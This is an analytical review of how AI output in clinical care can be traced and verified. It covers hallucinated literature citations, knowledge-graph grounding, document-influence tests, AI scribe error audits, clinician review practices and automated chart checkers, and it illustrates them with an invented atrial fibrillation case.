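If the practice deletes the March recording after 30 days, no one can trace the diagnosis back to the patient's words, and it could look the same as one the scribe made up. In He and Yu's model, an explicit marker replaces a source that is no longer available, so an investigator would at least know that a recording had existed.

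## Tracing AI answers back to the medical literature

A recording links a statement in the chart to the patient's words. For a general medical claim, such as "people with atrial fibrillation should take an anticoagulant", the corresponding link is a citation. Literature tools often attach citations to their answers, and an investigator can test each one in four ways:

- **Existence:** the source is real. A database lookup settles this in seconds.
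- **Relevance:** the source is about the right disease and question.
- **Support:** the source states or implies the claim. Somebody has to read it to find out.
- **Influence:** the source shaped the answer. Testing this means running the model again without it.

Suppose the emergency doctor in the invented case had asked a literature tool whether a 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation needs an anticoagulant, and the tool had answered yes with one citation. A real paper on knee surgery would pass only the existence test. A paper on diagnosing atrial fibrillation would be relevant but would not support a claim about treatment. A large trial of anticoagulants might support the claim, but the model could have written the answer from memory and added the citation afterwards. Even an answer that passed all four tests would have misled the doctor, because the patient did not have atrial fibrillation.

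### Citations from memory

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) measured how often citations pass the first two tests. The researchers wrote 36 scenarios about three pairs of neuromuscular diseases that doctors can confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. They asked LLMs questions about diagnosis, progression and treatment, then searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for every paper identifier the models gave.

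The researchers ran only four of the study's five models without asking for citations, and none of the four gave a relevant PubMed identifier. GPT-4.1 gave two identifiers, both for papers in unrelated fields, and two other models gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 89 references in the style of "Wolfe et al., 2016", which look respectable but are very hard to check. A PubMed search for that example returns more than 600 papers.

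The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim:

| Model | Identifiers | Relevant | Real paper in an unrelated field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

About 94% of the PubMed identifiers from Claude Opus 4.6 belong to real papers, but only 15.3% belong to relevant ones. Checking that an identifier exists is an especially weak test here because PubMed numbers its papers roughly in sequence, so a made-up number in the right range will usually match some paper. A doctor who looks up the number and finds a real article may not check whether it is relevant.

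The relevance figures are approximate because a program judged relevance by looking for disease terms, mainly in papers' titles. More importantly, the models answered from memory, without searching for papers. The results are a good reason to distrust identifiers from a general chatbot that has not searched, but they can't be used to estimate error rates for newer models or for clinical answer tools that retrieve documents first. Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that better prompts cannot solve the problem, but a test of one added instruction is weak evidence for that.

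### A database of statements with sources

The researchers' own system, HEG-TKG, supplies the model with statements that already have identifiers attached. It stores them in a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two things by a named relation, for example Duchenne muscular dystrophy and losing the ability to walk at age 9 to 13. The system works in four steps:

1. Facts from reference works on genetic and rare diseases form the core of the graph.
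2. Two LLMs separately extract further statements from PubMed abstracts. Each statement must come with a quotation and the paper's identifier.
3. A program grades the statements. Gold means that a statement comes from a reference work or matches one, silver that two models extracted it or two papers support it, and bronze that it has one model and one paper behind it.
4. When a doctor asks a question, the system retrieves the statements about the diseases concerned, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer from them.

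All 203 identifiers in the system's answers existed and passed the keyword test for relevance, a large improvement on generating identifiers from memory. However, two of the paper's stronger claims need more scrutiny.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that a clinician can trace every statement in the answers to its evidence, but only 37% of statements carried a citation in the text. They count the rest as traceable because the system saves the evidence it gave the model, on average 181 graph entries from 199 papers per scenario. But their instructions told the model that it "MAY -- and SHOULD" add its own clinical expertise, marked as such, and their supplement notes that answers can include features that are missing from the graph and come from the model's training. A clinician checking an uncited statement would therefore have a list of about 200 papers that may not include its source.

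The other claim is "99% claim-support agreement". GPT-4.1, the model that had written the answers, compared 200 cited statements with the abstracts of the cited papers. It classified 106 statements (53%) as directly supported by the abstract, 92 (46%) as neither supported nor contradicted, and two (1%) as contradicted. The 99% is therefore the share of statements that the abstract did not contradict, so a citation to an irrelevant paper would also count as agreement.

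The 53% probably underestimates real support, because an abstract leaves out most of a paper. None of the seven gold-grade citations in the sample had direct support in the abstract, compared with 67% of the bronze ones. Five of the seven were to a single care guideline whose abstract describes its structure, not its recommendations. The other two were real errors, both citing a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles. One of the study's neurologists had separately flagged that paper as the wrong source for a claim about the outlook in Guillain-Barré syndrome. It passes a keyword test for neuromuscular disease, so the system's perfect relevance score can include papers about the wrong disease.

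If the sampled citations were typical, about one statement in five (37% × 53%) would have a citation whose abstract directly supports it. To check the others, a doctor would need the full paper or the saved evidence, and might still find no support.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that traceability requires the graph's structure, because GPT-4.1 gave no verifiable citations when they supplied overlapping sources as plain text. But they had removed the identifiers from the plain text, and their prompt asked only for the name of a source where possible. A fairer comparison would have attached a PubMed identifier to each passage and told the model to preserve it. The graph may still be better, but this experiment can't separate the effect of its structure from that of having identifiers to copy.

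The study's most useful finding for investigators is that an AI reviewer's approval of a reference list is nearly worthless unless the reviewer can look up the references. Three LLM judges rated the verifiability of answers on a five-point scale. They gave an average of 4.34 to answers that GPT-4.1 wrote without any sources, almost as high as the 4.59 for HEG-TKG. Once the judges received the results of the PubMed lookups, the averages were 1.38 for GPT-4.1 and 4.65 for HEG-TKG.

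### Tools that search, and why their answers are hard to reconstruct

Many tools search for papers while answering, including DeepRare, an AI system that suggests diagnoses for patients with suspected rare diseases. According to Ahmed and colleagues, ten physicians reviewed its references in 180 cases and rated them 95.4% accurate on average. The failures included nonexistent web addresses and references for an incorrect diagnosis. The 95.4% is not comparable with the 53% for HEG-TKG, because physicians judging references in context apply a very different standard from a model checking abstracts for direct support.

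Ahmed and colleagues place such systems on a scale of four citation levels:

| Level | What the answer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No citations | An LLM answering from memory |
| 1 | A link, source name or passage | Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation |
| 2 | References from a live search | DeepRare |
| 3 | A verified identifier for every claim, with a grade for the evidence and its place in the course of the disease | HEG-TKG |

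HEG-TKG does not reach level 3 by this definition, because 63% of its statements have no identifier. The levels also describe the form of a citation more than its quality, so a level 2 answer that cites well-chosen papers could be far better supported than a level 3 answer that cites poor ones.

The distinction between levels 2 and 3 matters for reconstruction because a live search can return different documents each time. Suppose the emergency doctor had used a live-search tool in September without saving the answer, and an investigator entered the same question in October. Journals would have published new papers, the search engine might rank old ones differently, and the model might choose other search terms. Some links would also have stopped working, and Ahmed and colleagues cite a figure of about 25% within two years. If the October answer warned about bleeding, nobody could tell whether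 the September answer had too.

The remedy is to save the retrieved passages with the answer, as HEG-TKG does for each query. A tool with live search could do the same, for instance in the inputs field of a MedLog record. The vendor of a fixed database would also need to keep old versions of the database, because a paper's identifier leads to its current state, which might include a later correction or retraction.

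### Documents cited and documents that mattered

Saved passages also make it possible to test for influence. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, do this by removing one retrieved document at a time, generating the answer again and measuring the change:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Both changes run from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A document counts as influential if its score reaches a threshold, which gives four possible labels. The numbers in this table are from the paper's one worked example, the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality:

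| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used: 1 | Hallucinated citation: 1 |
| Not cited | Uncited influential: 7 | Low influence: 1 |

The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that contain the answer, so an ordinary citation check would have found no problems. But seven documents it did not cite changed the output when the researchers removed them, and one it did cite seemed to matter less.

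This example is weaker than it looks. The average influence score was 0.97, so removing almost any document produced an answer that shared hardly any words with the original. For a yes-or-no question, these changes more likely reflect rewording than seven further pieces of evidence. If the average covers all ten documents, even the lowest score was at least 0.65. The "hallucinated citation" would then have had a large effect in absolute terms and been labeled that way only because the threshold is at least the median score for that question.

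The method can also miss real influence. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the answer depended on having at least one of them. And a document can raise the probability of an answer without changing its wording. Faizan and Alharthi give a case in which removing a document cuts the probability of the chosen word from 90% to 60%. The model still chooses that word, so the score stays at zero. They would prefer to compare the probabilities directly, but their software did not provide them.

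The researchers did not measure influence across their full set of 7,405 general-knowledge questions, because each question would have needed about eleven model runs. Their results on that set show that good citations do not guarantee a correct answer, since their small model scored 71.6% for citing the right documents but answered only 53.5% of the questions correctly.

In a related test on medical questions, Ahmed and colleagues inserted 15 false statements into the evidence supplied to HEG-TKG. The answer remained correct in 12 cases, which is reassuring for patients but also means that the model was answering from memory instead of from the evidence supplied. In two cases it repeated the false statement, once advising that corticosteroids, a standard treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, are harmful in that disease. The researchers consider all 15 errors detectable because a clinician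 could follow the citation, but this protects a patient only if someone checks the citation before treatment.

An investigator would need the saved documents, the original prompt and the same model version to run either kind of test on a past answer. Even then, the test could show only what influenced the model's answer, which the doctor might have ignored.

### Several papers from one trial

Citations that pass all four tests can still make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Researchers often publish several papers from one clinical trial, such as a main report and a subgroup analysis. A tool that cites three papers from the same trial may seem to have three independent findings, much as the three documents in the invented case seemed to confirm one another.

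*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs make this mistake. In one case, the researchers gave the model the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, along with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE, and asked whether the added paper independently corroborated the claim. In a different session, they showed the model both papers and asked which one came from an independent study.

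GPT-5.5 identified the independent study in all ten attempts for each of three cases. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It treated exact repeats as duplicates or no change in all 45 attempts, so the error seems to depend on the second paper having new content and a new title.

In two further cases, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 study identifiers and told it to group papers by trial. Its errors fell from four out of five attempts to none in each case, and it still credited the independent trial. The same instruction did not help two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which made the error in every attempt.

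These are a handful of selected cases, and repeating the same input five times tests consistency but doesn't measure how common the error is. Still, the remedy would take little work. Many trials have a registration number, which a literature tool could store with each paper and use to group citations by trial. HEG-TKG's rule for a silver grade, as described, counts papers, so two reports from one trial could be enough to promote a statement.

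### Datasets of unknown origin

Sometimes a paper's own data have no traceable source. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people share data and practise analysing them. Neither dataset came with any information about when, where, why or how it was collected. The researchers found 125 studies that had built prediction models on the two datasets, and 86 review articles that cited the models.

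The data should have raised suspicion. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that they contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real records. Papers that tried to name a source for the stroke data variously cited clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and records from the consultancy McKinsey. When Gibson and a colleague questioned one paper, an author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. The journal retracted that paper in April 2026. QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works, reported a total of seven retractions by July.

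The effect of these models on patients is less clear. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three were in clinical use. The examples in Retraction Watch are statements in the papers, such as one that the authors were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. Such a statement does not establish that the model changed anyone's treatment. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that no policy document cited any of the studies. Kaggle maintains that synthetic data are legitimate for testing software and that these datasets are not meant as primary evidence for medical decisions. That is reasonable, but the website relies on users to describe where their uploaded data came from.

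These datasets are most likely to reach a clinical answer through the review articles. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, told Retraction Watch that there is "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers go back from a review to the original papers. A literature tool could quote a review accurately and pass every citation test even though the numbers behind the quotation came from patients who may never have existed.

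Reusing even a genuine dataset across studies can make evidence look more plentiful than it is. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found that 60 of them used the same 400 cases. Those studies could test 60 methods, but only on one group of patients. Reviewers can't always detect such overlap. In 2020, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* could not establish how much the datasets in its 51 studies overlapped, partly because some datasets came from public repositories without a clear version or access date.

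### AI-assisted reviews

Researchers now also use AI to write systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question, so some of the literature that clinical tools cite is itself produced partly with AI. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites an analysis in which only about 5% of reviews reported using machine learning, mostly to screen papers for inclusion. The true share could be higher, since some researchers may not have disclosed their use of AI.

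AI errors are harder to spot when a model screens articles than when it summarises them. Errors in a summary are visible in the text, but a wrongly excluded trial leaves no sentence or citation in the finished review for a reader to check. In one review of opioid policies that Moghaddam and Alipour describe, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, leaving 1,738 for people to assess. The final check estimated a false-exclusion rate of zero, with an upper confidence limit of 5%. Moghaddam and Alipour also cite a study in which LLM summaries of research were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad generalisations, for example by extending a result to patients the trial did not include.

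ARISMA is a proposed guideline for keeping these steps traceable. Review teams would record the model and version, the prompts, the type of input, the checks they made and the rule for human oversight. Before relying on an AI-assisted search, they would test whether it finds studies they already know are relevant. A person would have to approve each consequential decision, and AI-written text would count only as a draft based on verified data, never as evidence in itself.

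Moghaddam and Alipour developed the guideline from existing research and interviews with 21 specialists. They present it as a framework for reporting, not as proof that reviews become more accurate. Reviews already in print do not follow it. If a literature tool cites one of these reviews and the review does not mention AI, an investigator can't assume that a person read the underlying trials and would have to check the claim against the trial reports.

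## What counts as verification and how well clinicians do it

A doctor can truthfully say they reviewed a scribe's note whether they glanced at it or played back the recording before signing. An investigator who finds "reviewed" in a log therefore needs to know what the doctor compared the note with, because this determines which errors the review could have caught.

### Five kinds of check

This table orders the checks from weakest to strongest. The specific errors listed come from Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes.

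| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the note | Nothing by itself | Everything |
| Rereading for plausibility | Impossible statements, such as a body temperature of 13.7°C | Believable errors, such as half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
| Comparing with the transcript | Drafting errors, such as an ECG recorded as done before anyone had booked it | Misheard words, and anything nobody said aloud |
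| Comparing with the primary observation | Misheard words and misquoted results as well | A faulty or outdated observation |
| Repeating the observation | A faulty or outdated observation as well | Problems that come and go |

In the invented case, rereading the note would probably not have exposed the false diagnosis in March, because atrial fibrillation is believable in a 72-year-old with palpitations. The doctor might still have caught it from memory. A doctor's memory of the conversation does not come from the scribe's note, so comparing the two is independent verification, though a weak form. It works best in the minutes after the visit, it leaves no record, and only someone who was in the room can do it.

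The transcript is a better source, but it is only partly independent. It doesn't come from the note, so a clinician can use it to find mistakes that the language model made while drafting. In March it would have shown that the patient was asking a question. But if the speech-recognition software got a drug name wrong, the transcript and the note will contain the same wrong drug. A clinician could catch that error only by checking the recording or the prescription, or by asking the patient.

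The best check also depends on the statement. In September, the emergency doctor could have repeated the ECG, but another normal recording would have left the diagnosis open. Asking the patient whether anyone had ever told her she had the condition would have been quicker and more informative. For a potassium level, repeating the laboratory test is the better check, because the patient is unlikely to know the result.

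Each of these checks covers only the statements the clinician compared with a source. A doctor who compares three doses with the prescriptions has verified those doses but nothing in the past medical history. A useful record of verification would name the statement, the source, the person and the time. A signature supplies the person and the time, and HL7's verifier field adds little more.

### Why omissions are hard to see

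A missing allergy is harder to catch than a false statement because the text contains nothing to question. The reader has to know about the allergy already or find it in another source.

The natural way to check a note against the transcript is to look for support in the transcript for each sentence of the note. This exposes inventions and distortions but can miss every omission. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the transcript and look for each fact in the note. This takes longer because a transcript is usually much longer than a note and most of it doesn't belong in the note, so the reviewer has to keep deciding what matters.

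Reviewers may not agree on what matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of automated checking by the scribe audit team, reports this problem with AI models. When two models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance and 1 perfect agreement). A different pair of models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66.

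The same study audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections, and all 98 differed materially from their transcripts. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind in the collection for which the study gives a breakdown. AI models did the audit, and a concise note can properly leave things out. Still, the result suggests a strict comparison with the transcript would produce a long list of queries for almost any note, whoever wrote it.

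The main experiment tested LLM "judges", models that read a transcript and a note and look for problems. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a copy containing one planted error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202. The researchers measured how reliably eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the intact one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Reliability was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

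Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not make the judges useful for finding omissions, but having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact notes. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Neither version could find an omission if the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section omitted a finding that was still in the doctor's overall impression.

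Doctors may not share this weakness. The study cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. So the evidence that omissions are the hardest errors to catch is strong for AI reviewers but much weaker for clinicians. The argument from missing cues probably applies best to later readers, such as the emergency doctor, who must rely on the note because they weren't at the visit.

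### What official guidance asks of clinicians

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) found that official documents on AI scribes treat the clinician's review as the central safeguard against errors, but seldom define it or set aside time for it. The analysis covered 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health services. Thirteen deal with AI scribes directly, and the other 61 cover related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and AI in the public sector.

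Even firmly worded rules leave the method of verification open. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health requires clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete", and Manitoba's medical regulator tells them to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record. Neither rule specifies whether to check the note against the transcript, the audio, the patient's own confirmation or the clinician's memory. As written, a doctor could follow either rule by quickly rereading the note or by playing back the full recording.

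Some documents describe the errors clinicians should look for. Australia's safety commission warns about fabricated diagnoses, missing treatment steps and confusion between "medication" and "mediation". A Welsh health board warns that a scribe may turn "does" into "does not". A testing report from south-west England found errors in the summaries of every product it covered, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned a product's usual mistakes may therefore look for the wrong ones after an update.

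Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most and says the software should flag content that nobody has reviewed and block its disclosure until somebody has. This would stop an unread draft from leaving the practice, but it would not have helped in the invented case if the software counted the March signature as the review.

Organisations also have to approve a scribe before anyone uses it, for instance by completing a safety case and a privacy assessment. These steps can show that a product is unsuitable, but not that a particular note is correct. Few of the documents on scribes suggest how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect time for it.

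Atiku calls the resulting arrangement the "drafting fiction", the convention that AI-generated text remains a draft until a clinician approves it and then becomes a professional record. "Fiction" is meant as in "legal fiction", an assumption that is useful for assigning responsibility, and does not imply deceit. The convention is convenient because the clinician's approval reassures patients, controls what enters the record and settles who is responsible for it. Fox and colleagues note that, in Great Britain, the regulator also relies on clinician review in its position that a scribe which summarises consultations for that review is not a medical device.

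The weakness of approval is that it changes the status of the text without necessarily changing its reliability. In the invented case, the words "atrial fibrillation" were the same before and after the March signature, but afterward the hospital had every reason to read them as a doctor's diagnosis.

The term is Atiku's own and does not appear in the documents. Atiku chose the documents purposively, through web searches for PDFs, searches of official websites and references in documents already found, and ended the search in May 2026. The collection is not a census, so it cannot show what share of the world's guidance defines a proper review. The claim that guidance on scribes rarely does so is based mainly on thirteen documents.

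The selection rules may also have removed some of the most practical advice. Atiku excluded professional bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners because they have no regulatory authority, but a doctor who wants to know how to check a note might well ask one of them. Atiku coded the documents alone, and a second pass removed 344 of the 714 original codings. This suggests care, but also that much depended on one person's judgement.

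Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, use "oversight asymmetry" to describe a situation in which a reviewer has to verify AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so properly. The March doctor had the knowledge but perhaps not the time, while the emergency doctor had a chart full of documents but no access to the conversation behind them. The idea is a hypothesis to be tested, since it comes from 64 Reddit threads, and the material on AI documentation relies mainly on four of them.

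### How many errors reach the reviewer

The scribe audit's figure of about one note in three depends on how Fox and colleagues counted errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three products. An AI model searched every note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes.

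Several searches could report the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent fewer separate errors: about 265 under one way of grouping them, and between 352 and 529 under another. The scribes also had no access to patient records. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a link to the EHR might have prevented, lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The standard of proof matters far more. The researchers took 115 of the notes and applied four standards to the same 1,295 suspected errors:

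| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to refute where possible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, told to refute where possible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Depending on how errors are counted, the same scribes made errors in about a quarter of these notes or in nearly all of them. When a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference could easily come from how each vendor's errors were counted.

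Human reviewers did not settle which standard is right. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician each judged a blind sample. Together they upheld 32 of 33 findings, but they also considered all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors. Either the strict count is much too low by clinical standards, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a researcher shows them. Clinicians may also judge such errors inconsistently. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were real, and they agreed with one another only a little more than expected by chance.

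Similar results can also look very different depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025), which has authors from a scribe vendor, doctors labelled 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If errors occur independently, a 25-sentence note would have a 1 − 0.9853²⁵ = 31% chance of containing at least one, which is close to the rate of one note in three.

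The kinds of error in the audit are more useful than the total to a clinician with two minutes to spare. The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one note, a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. Doctors often give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so this error could have led someone to withhold it. Another 53 findings, all from one product, were diagnoses that the doctor had stated aloud but the note left out.

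The audit did not include notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than doctors do. It also did not measure how many errors a doctor would have caught before signing.

### What clinicians change

Studies of edits show what doctors do with real drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the AI drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. They divided the changes into 713 edits and coded what each one concerned. An edit could fall into several categories:

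| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

These clinicians changed clinical content as well as wording. In one of the study's examples, an edit changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. But the number of edits doesn't equal the number of errors, because some edits added detail to a statement that was already true, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy".

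The edits also can't show how often clinicians miss errors. Guo and colleagues selected only notes that clinicians had changed, so their sample leaves out untouched drafts, much as the Swedish study of editing times did. They compared drafts with final notes but not with the conversations, so they could not tell which false statements remained in the final notes.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) collected the transcript, the AI draft and the final note for 248 patients over four weeks at a Melbourne emergency department. The study's ethics approval required a line of text at the start and end of every AI-generated note so the researchers could find the notes in the EHR afterwards. An investigator would want these three documents, and the study shows that an ordinary hospital can keep them.

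Doctors added text to the drafts 872 times and deleted text 271 times. According to an automated comparison, 722 of the additions (83%) restored information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out. This is good evidence that clinicians notice some omissions, at least soon after seeing the patient. It doesn't show what share they notice, because nobody counted the omissions that remained in the final notes.

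Doctors added 18,140 words in total but deleted only 2,274, and they deleted nothing in at least half of the notes. In the past medical history, the section that contains the false diagnosis in the invented case, they made 35 deletions across all 248 notes. The drafts may have contained few false statements, or doctors may find it easier to add what they remember than to question a fluent sentence. The study had the documents needed to distinguish between these explanations, but it aimed to measure uptake and time savings and did not count the errors left in the final notes.

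Estimates of the time saved by AI scribes can assume very little checking. Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated that the scribe saved an average typist 7.1 hours over the 248 notes, or about 103 seconds per note. The calculation allows the doctor 45 seconds per note to read the draft once, at 238 words a minute, but no time to open the transcript. At that speed, a doctor could read about 400 words in 103 seconds, or roughly three minutes of conversation, so comparing the draft with a longer transcript would use up the whole saving. The vendor supplied the software, and the paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations, though company staff were absent during data collection.

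### Experiments with planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need drafts with known errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave primary-care physicians AI-generated replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*). The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors.

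Together, these figures imply a sample of only about 20 physicians, so the true miss rate could be much higher or lower. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians reliably catch errors in review. A visit note contains many more statements to check than a typical reply to a patient, and the doctor has to divide attention between the note and the next patient.

The comparison with scribes is uncertain in the other direction too. A doctor reviewing a scribe's note has just heard the whole conversation, and may recognise errors that the simulation's participants, who had never met the patient, could not have spotted. The experiment is probably a better model for the emergency doctor reading a summary in September than for the primary-care doctor in March.

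Doctors may also behave differently with real messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots few clinicians used AI drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending. A doctor who rewrites most of a draft has more chance to notice an error than one who only approves it, but a doctor can also soften the tone of a message and leave a wrong dose in it.

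Multiplying the scribe audit's error rate (one draft in three) by the share of errors that doctors missed in this study (two thirds) does not give a valid estimate of how many signed notes still contain an error. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of error, and the audit's figure depends on a strict standard of proof. Fox and colleagues describe testing what clinicians catch in their own set of notes as the obvious next step. That test would provide the number an investigator most needs from this research.

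Less direct evidence also suggests that clinicians find fewer errors than a systematic search does. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Some of the difference may be false alarms by the software. Fox and colleagues also report a warning, from a workshop held by the British medicines regulator, that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. If so, clinicians could miss a larger share of an AI scribe's remaining errors even as the scribe improves.

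These experiments measure whether a reviewer corrects a draft, while trials in which doctors receive wrong diagnostic advice measure whether the error changes their decision.

### Links from sentences to sources

Checking would be easier if the reader did not have to search for the evidence. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a tool that lets clinicians click a sentence in an AI-generated chart summary to open the original note beside it, with the closest matching sentence scrolled into view and highlighted.

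Forty-six medical students, residents and senior doctors tried the tool on invented patient charts. They gave it a high average score of 86.25 out of 100 on the ten-item System Usability Scale questionnaire. Participants liked being able to check the statements that mattered without losing their place, and one said that seeing the exact line made the summary much easier to trust.

The researchers planted no errors and did not measure whether participants caught any, so the score shows that clinicians found the tool pleasant and easy to use, but not whether the summaries deserved their trust. Two of the three authors also work for the tool's vendor, Abstractive Health, and so had an interest in the result.

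The way the tool finds its matches also calls for caution. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculates the cosine similarity between the lists for two sentences:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A result near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction, which usually means the sentences are about the same thing. If the best match scores at least 0.70, the tool labels the sentence "verified". But sentences on the same subject can contradict each other. "The patient has atrial fibrillation" and "The patient wonders whether she has atrial fibrillation" might well exceed the threshold, although the second doesn't support the first. Parambath and colleagues chose 0.70 through internal clinical review, without formal validation. An investigator who finds this label in a log can conclude only that similar text exists.

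In the invented case, clicking on the September diagnosis would have opened the June discharge summary with "atrial fibrillation" highlighted. The emergency doctor would probably have felt more confident. The link would have been accurate, but it would have led back only one step, to another AI-written document. Links also cannot reveal an omission, because the missing information has no sentence to click.

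Links could still help an investigator if the software logged the clicks, because the log would show which statement the doctor wanted to check and which passage appeared. This would be better evidence of verification than a signature or an ordinary access log, though the doctor might still have misread the passage.

### Automatic checks against the chart

VeriFact, an AI system from Chung and colleagues, automatically checks a text against the patient's record. It splits the text into separate statements, searches the record for relevant passages and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. Fox and colleagues report that on AI-generated accounts of hospital stays, the best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%).

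That is impressive for a task that few doctors have time to do thoroughly. It still leaves disagreement on about 7 statements in 100, or roughly two in a summary of 30. The overall figure also doesn't distinguish between wrongly questioning a true statement, which wastes a minute, and approving a false one, which can harm a patient.

High agreement is also easier when most statements are supported. If clinicians consider 93 of 100 statements to be supported, a program that approves everything will agree with them 93% of the time without catching any of the other seven. A hospital choosing such a checker should therefore ask what share of the unsupported statements it catches and how many of its warnings are false.

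However accurate the model becomes, a checker that starts from the statements in a summary can't find a fact that the summary leaves out. The companion study by Fox and colleagues suggests that omissions need a separate check that starts from the source, though even that check missed most of them.

The checker also depends on the chart being right. In September, VeriFact could have compared "history of atrial fibrillation" with the patient's record, found the same diagnosis in the June discharge summary and approved it. The approval would correctly indicate that the chart supports the statement, but wouldn't establish whether the patient has the disease.

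A hospital with good provenance records could reduce this risk by having the checker ignore passages that derive from unverified AI output, though the checker would then also question some true diagnoses. In the invented case, the checker would have found a normal ECG, no anticoagulant on the medication list and nothing to support the diagnosis, so the emergency doctor would have had a reason to ask the patient.

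## Testing whether AI output changed the decision

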